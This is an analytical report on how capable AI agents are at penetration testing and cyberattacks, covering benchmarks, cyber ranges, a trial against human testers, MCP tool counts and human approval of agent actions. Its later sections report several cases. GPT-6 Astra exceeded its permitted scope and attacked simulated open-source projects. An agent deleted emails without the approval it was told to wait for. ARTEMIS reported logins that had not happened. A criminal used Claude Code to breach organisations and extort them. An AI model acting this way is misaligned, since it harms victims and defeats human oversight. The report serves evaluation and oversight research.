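Sometimes an agent's tools can't easily recover information it lacks. In *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, Ibrahim and Salama (2026) gave models 127 encrypted files and asked which of seven families of encryption method had produced each one. An organisation with incomplete records may need to know this when it replaces old encryption. Random guessing would get 14.3% right.

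The researchers varied whether the model saw the file's name and whether it had tools to measure how random the file's contents were and check if its length fitted a particular pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | No filename | Filename |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 30.8 | 71.7 |
| Tools | 41.3 | 92.9 |

Hiding the filename lowered the scores of the models without tools by 40.9 points. Tools seem to have recovered 10.5 points, about a quarter of that loss. This may overstate their effect, because the runs with tools used a different agent and model from those without. The three models without tools averaged 30.8%, but the best of them reached 37.3%, only 4 points below the agent with tools. With 127 files, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

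The second row of the table is a fairer comparison because the same agent had the same tools in both cases. Seeing the filename raised its score by 51.6 points. However, the filenames contained the name of the encryption method, so a simple text-matching program that read only the names got every file right. In practice, an agent might find a folder name or a colleague's note that narrows down the possibilities without giving the answer away. Its score would then probably fall between 41.3% and 92.9%.

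The encrypted files contained more useful information than the agent extracted. A conventional statistical classifier trained on labelled examples correctly identified 69.2% of the files in a larger collection of 7,000, and a fixed rule based mainly on file size identified 47.2%. The agent's 41.3% came from a different collection, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the agent made poor use of its measurements.

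### From a purpose-built toolkit to standard tools

In 2025, agents appeared to need special software to attack a network of many computers. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a toolkit called Incalmo, which turned a model's general description of its next move into exact commands. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests of six models on ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 machines. One of the networks imitated the one involved in a major data theft from Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

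With Incalmo, the models completely compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and the only partial success was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied from one of them. These counts combine results from all six models, so they don't show that any one model could compromise all nine networks.

The researchers built some of Incalmo's tools for these particular scenarios, and the networks had no active defences, so the results probably overstate how well the same agents would do elsewhere. They still show that the models' general plans were often good enough when other software handled the details. The difficulty was carrying out those plans across many machines.

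By January 2026, a newer model could do some of this without Incalmo. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on "a minority of the networks" with only standard, open-source tools. In the Equifax simulation, it obtained all the personal records.

More detailed results from Anthropic show that the change was limited. On one range, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials with standard tools, but so few trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%. On five of the nine ranges, it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

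In these trials, Sonnet 4.5 had lost only the software that translated its plans into commands. Its computer still had the open-source programs that penetration testers use. The model could now do part of the translation itself, and in the Equifax simulation it recognised a publicly known weakness without looking it up. The amount of computation also affects such results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models kept making progress on its own ranges as it let them use more tokens.

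A Northwestern University study, *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. The researchers concluded that agents still struggle to use specialised security tools. They tested six systems on 120 deliberately vulnerable targets, most of which involved a single application, and recorded how far each system got through eleven milestones, beginning with finding out which services were running.

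The strongest system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.5. It could use any program installed on a standard security-testing computer, but it often wrote its own short scripts to examine a website when an established scanner, with thousands of ready-made checks, would have been faster and more reliable. The researchers suspect this is because such tools appear too rarely in the model's training data. The agent also switched between approaches without finishing them, and checked different parts of similar systems from one run to the next.

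This criticism comes from reading the agent's runs, and the researchers didn't report making the same agent use a scanner and comparing the results. They also built CheckMate, which gives the model a library of prepared actions for specialised tools and lets a separate planning program choose among them. CheckMate improved the success rate by more than 20% over Claude Code and cut time and cost by more than half. Since it changes both the planning and the tools, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

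Wang, Shi and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different harness, OpenInterpreter, and ran Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini model. Neither combination got as far as confirming a specific weakness in any target. Good results therefore depended on both the harness and the model, so a comparison that changes both shows little about the effect of the tools.

The Northwestern and Anthropic tests both used Sonnet 4.5, so the model's age can't explain why their results look so different. The tasks and what the researchers measured explain more. Anthropic measured whether the agent could complete an attack across a network without Incalmo. The Northwestern researchers also looked at how efficiently the agent worked and whether it chose the tools an experienced tester would choose. An agent that writes its own scripts can therefore succeed in Anthropic's test and still look clumsy in Northwestern's.

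The success counts are also closer than they first appear, because Sonnet 4.5 failed on most of Anthropic's ranges without the toolkit. Together, the two studies suggest that the model became better at working without specialised tools before it became good at using them. Developers have released much stronger models since, so this weakness may already be smaller.

### What removing a tool can't measure

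An ablation works best when the agent can't replace the removed tool. A capable agent with a command line can often write a replacement, and one with internet access may be able to download the original. The experiment then measures only how much better the tool is than its replacement.

A hypothetical agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with a scanner. When testers remove the scanner, the agent writes a simple one and solves 57. If it had no way of examining the network at all, it would solve 20. The ablation therefore measures a difference of 3 tasks, which is what a company would lose by removing this scanner. The agent's dependence on being able to scan is much larger, at 40 tasks.

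To get the second number, testers would have to block every substitute. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests remove Python from the computer or prevent Python from running commands. This is harder than removing one tool from the agent's list, and testers would still have to read the agent's logs to see what it used instead. It could also make the test less realistic. An agent in ordinary use may have many substitutes, so a test in a sealed sandbox might exaggerate how much withholding the tool would protect an organisation.

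Data, computing power and account access are much harder for an agent to replace than code. An agent can write a password-guessing program, but that won't give it the processors to try 95 quadrillion passwords. If Amouyal and colleagues had removed the company's database instead of the tools for analysing it, the agent couldn't have written a query to recover the records. A small effect from removing a program therefore doesn't imply that removing one of these other resources would have a small effect too.

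The results also apply only to the model researchers tested. In 2025, removing Incalmo stopped almost every attack, but several months later a newer model could sometimes carry out attacks without it. Criminals can also give a weaker model a ready-made toolkit instead of waiting for a model that doesn't need one.

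## Trials on test networks and against human testers

Penetration testers work through a long chain of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. They map a network, look for a machine with a weakness, break into it and use what they find there to reach the next one. An ablation can measure what one tool adds to this work. To measure how much of the whole job an agent can do, researchers give it a goal and the usual security programs, then record how far it gets on a cyber range or compare its findings with those of human professionals.

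### Scoring a 32-step attack

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control. An agent starts with access to the network and gets credit for each step it completes. Because a model's results can vary between attempts, AISI gives most recent models ten attempts and reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that finished the whole attack. It also sets a token limit of up to 100 million per attempt.

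Completing the whole attack takes great reliability. If an agent had one try at each step and a 98% chance of succeeding, it would complete all 32 steps about 52% of the time (0.98³²), falling to 19% if its chance per step were 95%. These figures aren't predictions, because real agents can try again after a mistake and AISI's steps vary in difficulty. But they help explain why a model can do well on single security tasks and still often fail to finish a range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

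Step counts can also make an incomplete attack look more advanced than it is. In AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best single run on this range completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. Those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack, or 43%. The April report on Mythos Preview gives an estimate of 20 hours for the whole attack, so any figure for the human hours an agent replaced on this range is rough.

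### Results on The Last Ones

With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and raised Opus 4.6's average to 16 steps. The person running the agent can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and was the first model to complete the attack. It finished all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged about 18 in the other seven. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed 3 of 10 attempts and a later version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between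 about 7% and 65%.

The later version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The best models of February had completed fewer than two steps on average. In April, the earlier Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so its failure was only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

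AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI can no longer use it to find the length at which these models begin to fail.

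### A range without a planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, in every completed run. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route left for the agent to find, and its security is stronger. AISI spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

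GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50.

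Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with creating it. A fair comparison would use the time human attackers take to break into the same network.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built or repaired tools when the existing ones weren't enough. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before.

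A set-up mistake made the task easier by letting the agents contact more of the internal network than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but their position was much like that of an attacker who already controls one machine inside. The 23 successes are good evidence that the models can get from such a foothold to control of the target, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so ordinary customers shouldn't expect the same results.

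### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used the live computer science network of a large university, with about 8,000 machines, rather than a test range, which contains only what its designers put there. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses, and gave several agents the same kind of computer and the same targets.

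The researchers built one of these agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. A supervising model divides up the work and writes instructions for helper agents, and a separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. The researchers tested two versions. One used GPT-5 for everything, while the other used a mix of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to supervise helpers that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran both versions for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

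Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, which ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness. The difficulty score was DC + EC, where DC is how hard the weakness was to detect and EC is how hard it was to exploit. A tester who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it got a difficulty score of DC − 0.2 × EC.

| | Reports | Valid reports | Total score | Professionals outscored | Cost per hour |
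|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 9 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 9 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 5 | $18 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 0 | about $60 |

The paper's abstract says that the agent beat nine of ten professionals and that it cost $18 an hour, but these figures belong to different versions. The version that beat nine professionals cost about as much as a human tester, while the $18 version beat five, one of them by only 0.2 points.

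Standard penetration tests don't reward difficulty this way, so the scoring might have favoured one side. It doesn't seem to have changed the rank of the better version of ARTEMIS, which also comes second on severity alone. The professional with the highest severity score (64, compared with the agent's 54) finished fourth overall because their findings were technically simpler.

False alarms were the agents' clearest weakness. Two of the 11 reports from the mixed version were wrong, as were five of the 11 from the GPT-5 version. Of the 71 reports the ten professionals submitted, two were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

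ARTEMIS missed an important flaw because it couldn't operate programs through a graphical screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported lesser faults in the same system and moved on. Working in text helped it once, when it got into an old server whose web page wouldn't load in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on that machine.

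To test whether ARTEMIS lacked the skill to find the weaknesses it had missed, the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four that people had found. It found each one at one or more of the hint levels. Its main difficulty was therefore recognising where to look. The best professionals were also more likely to use a weakness to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it immediately.

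The harness made a large difference in this trial. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS but only two when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which stopped after less than 20 minutes. But on the capture-the-flag tasks of Cybench, ARTEMIS scored only slightly higher than a simple harness with the same model (48.6% against 45.9%). Its advantage seems to come from organising long tasks. It ran up to eight helpers at once, so it could follow a promising lead immediately, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

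The hourly prices exclude the cost of supervising the agents. A member of the research team watched every run and could stop it at any time, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. If the person watching the $18 agent earned a tester's wage, the total would be $78 an hour, more than the tester alone. Having one person watch several agents at once would lower the supervision cost per agent. Someone would also have to check the reports, nearly half of which were wrong.

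The trial included only ten people, too few for firm statistical conclusions. They also had less time to follow up leads than in a normal penetration test, which lasts one or two weeks. The trial is still useful because it took place on a real network, but the models are more than a year old, so its scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Earlier failures, stage by stage

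Results were much worse on *PentestEval*, a benchmark also published in December 2025, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues. They divided a penetration test into six stages: collecting information about the target, gathering possible weaknesses, discarding those that don't apply, deciding which to attack next, writing the attack, and correcting it if it fails. They left out the first stage, which standard tools handle by a fixed procedure, and tested nine models on the other five with 346 tasks from 12 vulnerable web systems.

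The models succeeded less than half the time in most stages, and only about a quarter of the time in deciding what to attack and writing the attack. PentestGPT, a system that guides a human tester, completed 39% of whole tests when a person carried out its steps and 31% when software did. Two fully automatic agents completed 3% and 6%.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, which came out in early 2025, and most were already old. The benchmark compares answers with experts' solutions, so it may also have marked down some models for choosing a different approach that would have worked. The figures are best read as a record of where models failed before the improvements of 2026.

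Later models have done well on other tests of the same skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown weaknesses in real software, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defence consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages and reports that a leading model completed them all. Neither used the 346 tasks, so the exact improvement at each stage is unknown. But a model that failed three times out of four at choosing its next target, and could not recover, could not have completed Zero Energy.

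### Finding weaknesses without causing damage

On most test networks, an agent faces no penalty for crashing a server on the way to its goal, but a real customer would care. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Ho, scored agents separately on the weaknesses they found and the harm they did.

Four fairly small models each spent 30 minutes on a simulated business website and 30 minutes on a simulated water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the service still worked for a normal user. At the plant, it also checked whether chemical levels were safe. The availability score is the share of checks passed. On the website, Ho also counted how often an agent exposed personal records, including repeated views of the same record.

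| Model | Website: found (of 11) | Website: checks passed | Website: records exposed | Plant: found (of 10) | Plant: checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 65% | 4,659 | 8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 | 100% | 21,619 | 2 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Claude Haiku found by far the most weaknesses at the water plant, but the plant failed its checks for roughly 25 of the 30 minutes, so the plant's owner would probably rank Haiku last. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found the most weaknesses without interrupting the service, but it opened personal records thousands of times, far more than it needed to prove the weakness existed.

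The other two models did no recorded harm, but they also found almost no weaknesses, so they may have avoided harm through lack of skill rather than care. To show that it can work safely, an agent would have to find most of the weaknesses and keep the service and the records intact, and none of the four did both.

Each model ran only once on each system, so another run might have gone differently. Ho calculated a risk-management score as 1/(1 + L), where L is the weighted total of harmful events. Runs with no recorded exposure or unsafe change still scored 0.69 instead of 1, so the raw counts are easier to interpret than the score.

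To find a weakness, an agent has to understand how a system can fail, but to work safely it also has to know what depends on that system, how much strain the system can take and when to stop and ask. An agent that is better at attacking doesn't necessarily know more about working safely. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes a model that got a perfect score on a public test of exploitation but went beyond its permitted scope in outside tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that AISI saw the same model attack simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of one set of simulations. In July 2026, AISI detected through its monitoring that data was leaving a system on which it was testing an agent.

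### What agents did and what people kept

| Part of the work | Who did it in these trials |
|---|---|
| Mapping the network and choosing targets | Agents |
| Exploiting weaknesses and moving between machines | Agents |
| Building a tool when the standard ones fail | Agents, on Zero Energy |
| Writing up findings | Agents |
| Checking that findings are real | Agents first, then people |
| Setting the scope and the rules | People |
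| Watching for danger and stopping a run | People |
| Judging what a weakness or an interruption would cost the business | People |
| Repairing the systems and answering for the result | People |

The agents had taken over most of the technical work, which fills most of a tester's hours. But the lower half of the table doesn't show that agents can't do those tasks. In ARTEMIS, the university's policy set the limits and its staff arranged the repairs, and Ho wrote the rules for the water plant in advance. Nobody asked an agent to negotiate the scope of a test with a plant manager, so these trials provide no evidence of how well it would do.

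Unlike the other tasks, responsibility for the result wouldn't pass to the agent as it became more capable. If a test shuts down a water plant, the owner will want an explanation, and perhaps compensation, from a person or company that agreed to do the work. Whoever is responsible has a reason to keep control of the test's scope and the power to stop the agent, even if the agent is better at everything else.

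### Would a security team have stopped them?

These trials leave out the people who defend a network. AISI acknowledges that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools and does not penalize agents for setting off alarms. A company's security team might notice an intruder early, disconnect the affected machine and change its passwords. An agent that completes all 32 steps in the trial might get through only five against such a team.

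Zero Energy partly answers this objection because it had automated protection, which the Astra models overcame. But Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that neither people nor AI responded to the attack, and that one built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A larger one would have given the agents more ways in but also more to search through.

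ARTEMIS worked on a live network with real security measures, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than the live setting suggests. AISI had models search a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks, and the models found several real faults. Models can therefore find mistakes in a system that security specialists maintain, although in this case those specialists were helping with the search.

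*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper by the company Alias Robotics, reports that AI agents' success rate in attacks fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, once an automated defender began changing the network during the attack. The range is wide enough to offer evidence both for and against the view that active defence works. Alias Robotics sells such defences, so it has an interest in the result.

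Many organisations don't monitor their networks at night, so an unguarded range may be fairly realistic for them. At the median speed on Zero Energy, an agent starting from a foothold at 6 pm on a Friday would finish at about 9:30 am on Saturday. A team that monitors around the clock would have about 15 hours to notice the attack, while one that next reads its alerts on Monday would find out about two days after the agent had finished.

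## Counts of tools in use and of human approval

In all of these experiments and trials, researchers chose the agent's tools. To learn which tools people give agents in ordinary work, and how often anyone checks how agents use them, researchers have to count what developers publish and install, and what users approve.

### Finding and sorting 177,436 tools

Stein's count for AISI, the largest public one, was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants to foresee how agents will change payments. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned an MCP server and had a star from at least one user, then added servers from Smithery, an online directory. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code, and dropped servers that didn't clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February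 2026, with 177,436 tools.

The model that labelled the tools by CAISI's scheme also sorted each server by whether it works in one fixed setting, such as a single company's service, or in an open one, such as the whole web. To match tools to occupations, Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs, which lists 18,796 work tasks. The model couldn't process a list that long at once, so Stein grouped the tasks into 400 clusters and the clusters into 12 broad fields. For each tool, the model picked a field, then one of about 33 clusters in that field, then one of about 47 tasks in that cluster, so it compared about 92 options instead of 18,796. People who sorted a sample of servers without seeing the model's answers agreed with its choice of field 78% of the time. The narrower choices were less reliable, so Stein mostly reports results by field.

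### What a download measures

Outsiders can't see how often a company's agents call a tool, so Stein estimated use from downloads. NPM and PyPI, the registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python software, publish monthly download figures, which covered 3,854 of the servers (about a fifth).

A programmer who installs a server once may use it many times or never. An automated system that sets up a new virtual machine every hour may download the same server each time. The download figures also leave out saved copies, servers that run on someone else's computer, and connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot.

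Stein also converted server downloads into tool uses by counting each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has eight tools that click or type and two that read the page, each installation adds eight uses of action tools and two of perception tools, even if the agent only ever reads. A few popular servers can therefore change the totals substantially. Thirteen servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, and another thirteen account for 43% of PyPI downloads.

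### More acting, and more ways to pay

Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Stein's summary for AISI gives the starting share as 24%. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. But action tools make up only 36% of published tools, so the rise has more to do with what people install than with what developers publish.

Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove most of this change. General-purpose tools, which work in open settings, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that can act. Perception tools mostly stayed in fixed settings. Agents therefore seem to be gaining the power to change things mainly in settings where their owners have the least control over what the agents encounter.

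The rise from 27% to 65% is probably too large to be an artifact of the method. But much of it may come from a few browser packages such as Microsoft's Playwright, which programmers also use to test their own websites.

The number of servers that can make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The AISI summary gives an increase from 46 to over 1,200 for the year to January 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency. They grew about as fast as public tools of all kinds, which increased about 36-fold over the same 13 months, from 4,888 to roughly 177,000. At the end of that period, payment servers made up about 8% of all servers.

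In O*NET surveys, workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools support occupations with middling scores, such as systems administration, but high-scoring financial occupations have more action tools than the general pattern predicts. That pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

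The existence of a server that can make payments also doesn't prove that agents are using it to pay. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech in June 2026, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants were using agents mainly for recommendations and that people still carried out the transactions. Server counts may miss some agent payments too. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists new protocols built specifically for agents at online checkouts, and payments made through these needn't involve an MCP server.

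### How much lies outside coding

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads. Other fields account for the remaining third of the tools (about 57,700) and tenth of the downloads (roughly 7.8 million of 78 million). Business, finance and customer service make up the largest part of this remainder, with 18% of all tools and 5% of all downloads.

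However, "outside IT" is narrower than "outside coding", because Stein's IT field includes groups of search tools and security tools. A web search or a scanner may therefore count as IT even when nobody is writing software. The share of tools outside coding must be more than a third, but the published categories don't show how much more.

The share also depends on the data source. Smithery records uses of servers, including remote ones that nobody downloads. Stein puts IT's share of that use at 80%, though an appendix gives 65% or 75%, depending on the method. Research and technical analysis accounts for up to 23% of use on Smithery, but 3% of downloads. Stein also collected figures from other companies' services, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds one for its API, through which other companies' programs use Claude.

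| Unit of count | Share in computing work |
|---|---|
| Downloads of MCP servers | 90% |
| Published MCP tools | 67% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | 58% |
| Tool calls through Anthropic's API | almost 50% |
| Requests to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | 30% |

The categories differ a little from row to row, but not by enough to explain a range from 30% to 90%. The sources also cover different users, since programmers install packages from NPM, while people who want to book a restaurant use something like Comet. The claim that "agents now mostly act" is therefore safest when limited to programmers' agents. Stein's count would miss the garden centre's agent, which has a search tool that Anthropic runs and a private connection to the stock database. It would probably also miss a bank's internal tools, which could have the highest stakes.

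Agents that make their own tools will widen this gap. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and the true share is probably higher because Stein's method detects only clearly labelled help. Those servers were public, but the 39 tools that the OpenSage agent wrote for itself did not need a registry. Stein expects the counting method to stop working if agents routinely build the tools they need.

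Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found that the growth of MCP projects on GitHub peaked in March 2026, just after Stein's data end, so extending Stein's curve would have overshot. The MCP registry, however, was still growing fast in the summer. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August. In those 39 days, the share of servers that run only remotely rose from 43% to 50%. Fewer than half of the registry's servers now come as a publicly downloadable package, so download counts are a weaker guide than they were for Stein.

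### How often a person is involved

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API in late 2025 and early 2026 and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person was involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, and the typical case was an email to a customer.

The 73% figure for human involvement is best read as an upper limit. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, those of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only sorting messages that people had written. The figure can also miss involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Involvement also doesn't imply approval, since someone who steers a conversation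 hasn't necessarily agreed to each tool call.

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, agents that make 10,000 calls a day would take about 80 irreversible actions daily. The two percentages don't show whether a person was involved in those particular calls, so the share that was both irreversible and unsupervised could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. Long coding sessions include hundreds of small file edits, so they account for many of the calls in a sample and may make agents as a whole look safer than those that write to customers. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

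The figures above cover only one developer's customers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 public applications that connect models to MCP servers. It found that 90.8% keep some log of what happens, but only 37.2% hold a tool call until a person approves it, although the standard's draft text recommends that a person always be able to refuse. For example, the chat program NextChat records the model's request and runs it immediately, while ChatMCP opens a box that the user has to answer first. The percentages give every application equal weight, though one popular program with an approval step could have more users than hundreds of small ones without it.

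Companies' own accounts suggest some caution. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said their firm let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Opinion seldom moves that far in a month, so some of the drop may be because different people answered.

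### Approving every step and being able to interrupt

An approval step makes the agent wait until someone agrees to an action, whereas with interruption the agent carries on unless someone notices a problem and stops it in time. If the garden centre's manager has to approve the frost warning, they can stop a bad email before it goes out, but a manager who is only watching may notice the mistake after the first 200 customers have received it. However, approval requires someone's attention at every step, including the hundreds where nothing is wrong.

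As users of Claude Code gain experience, they tend to rely less on manual approval and interrupt the agent more often. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Users said they interrupted to supply a correction or missing technical detail in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17%. These are everyday problems, so the interruption rate is weak evidence that users would catch something dangerous.

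Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this figure doesn't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one. To test that, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of these people, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

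An automated filter blocked 937 of the same commands. People refused only 6 that the filter would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was promoting the filter. The company made the filter the default for many Claude Code users that August and announced the same for most Claude apps in October, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

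People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in its ordinary human-approval condition accepted 40% of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do and refused 60%. Those who had written rules in advance accepted 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, but their rules had already settled some cases, so the two groups weren't judging the same mix. A 60% refusal rate is well above 13.6% but still far from reliable, and how often people have to answer may be part of the reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

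One remedy would be to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. But people can defer to an agent on large decisions too. In the trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they should have chosen it half the time or less on average.

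Interruption fails when the person can't reach the controls. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) retells the case of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who in February 2026 told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. The agent apparently lost the instruction while condensing the contents of the large inbox, and it began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The rule about waiting was an instruction to the model. If the harness had held each deletion until Yue approved it, no email would have been deleted without approval, even after the model lost the instruction.

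Breeden considers a person in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic", and the figures from Claude Code support that. If a harness required approval only for irreversible actions, a person would get about eight requests per thousand calls at Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, few enough that they might still read each one. But the harness would first have to identify the irreversible actions, which is hard to do in advance when a browser can press any button on any website.

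## Attack campaigns in which agents ran the tools

An approval step protects other people only if the person responding to it wants to avoid harming them. A criminal running an agent already intends the harm, and the victims have not agreed to be targeted. The public learns about such agents mainly through accounts that AI developers and security companies publish after discovering an attack or finding the attacker's records.

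### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal gave the agent a goal and standing instructions. Working from a command line, the agent looked for vulnerable systems, broke into them and helped decide which data to copy. It then read stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

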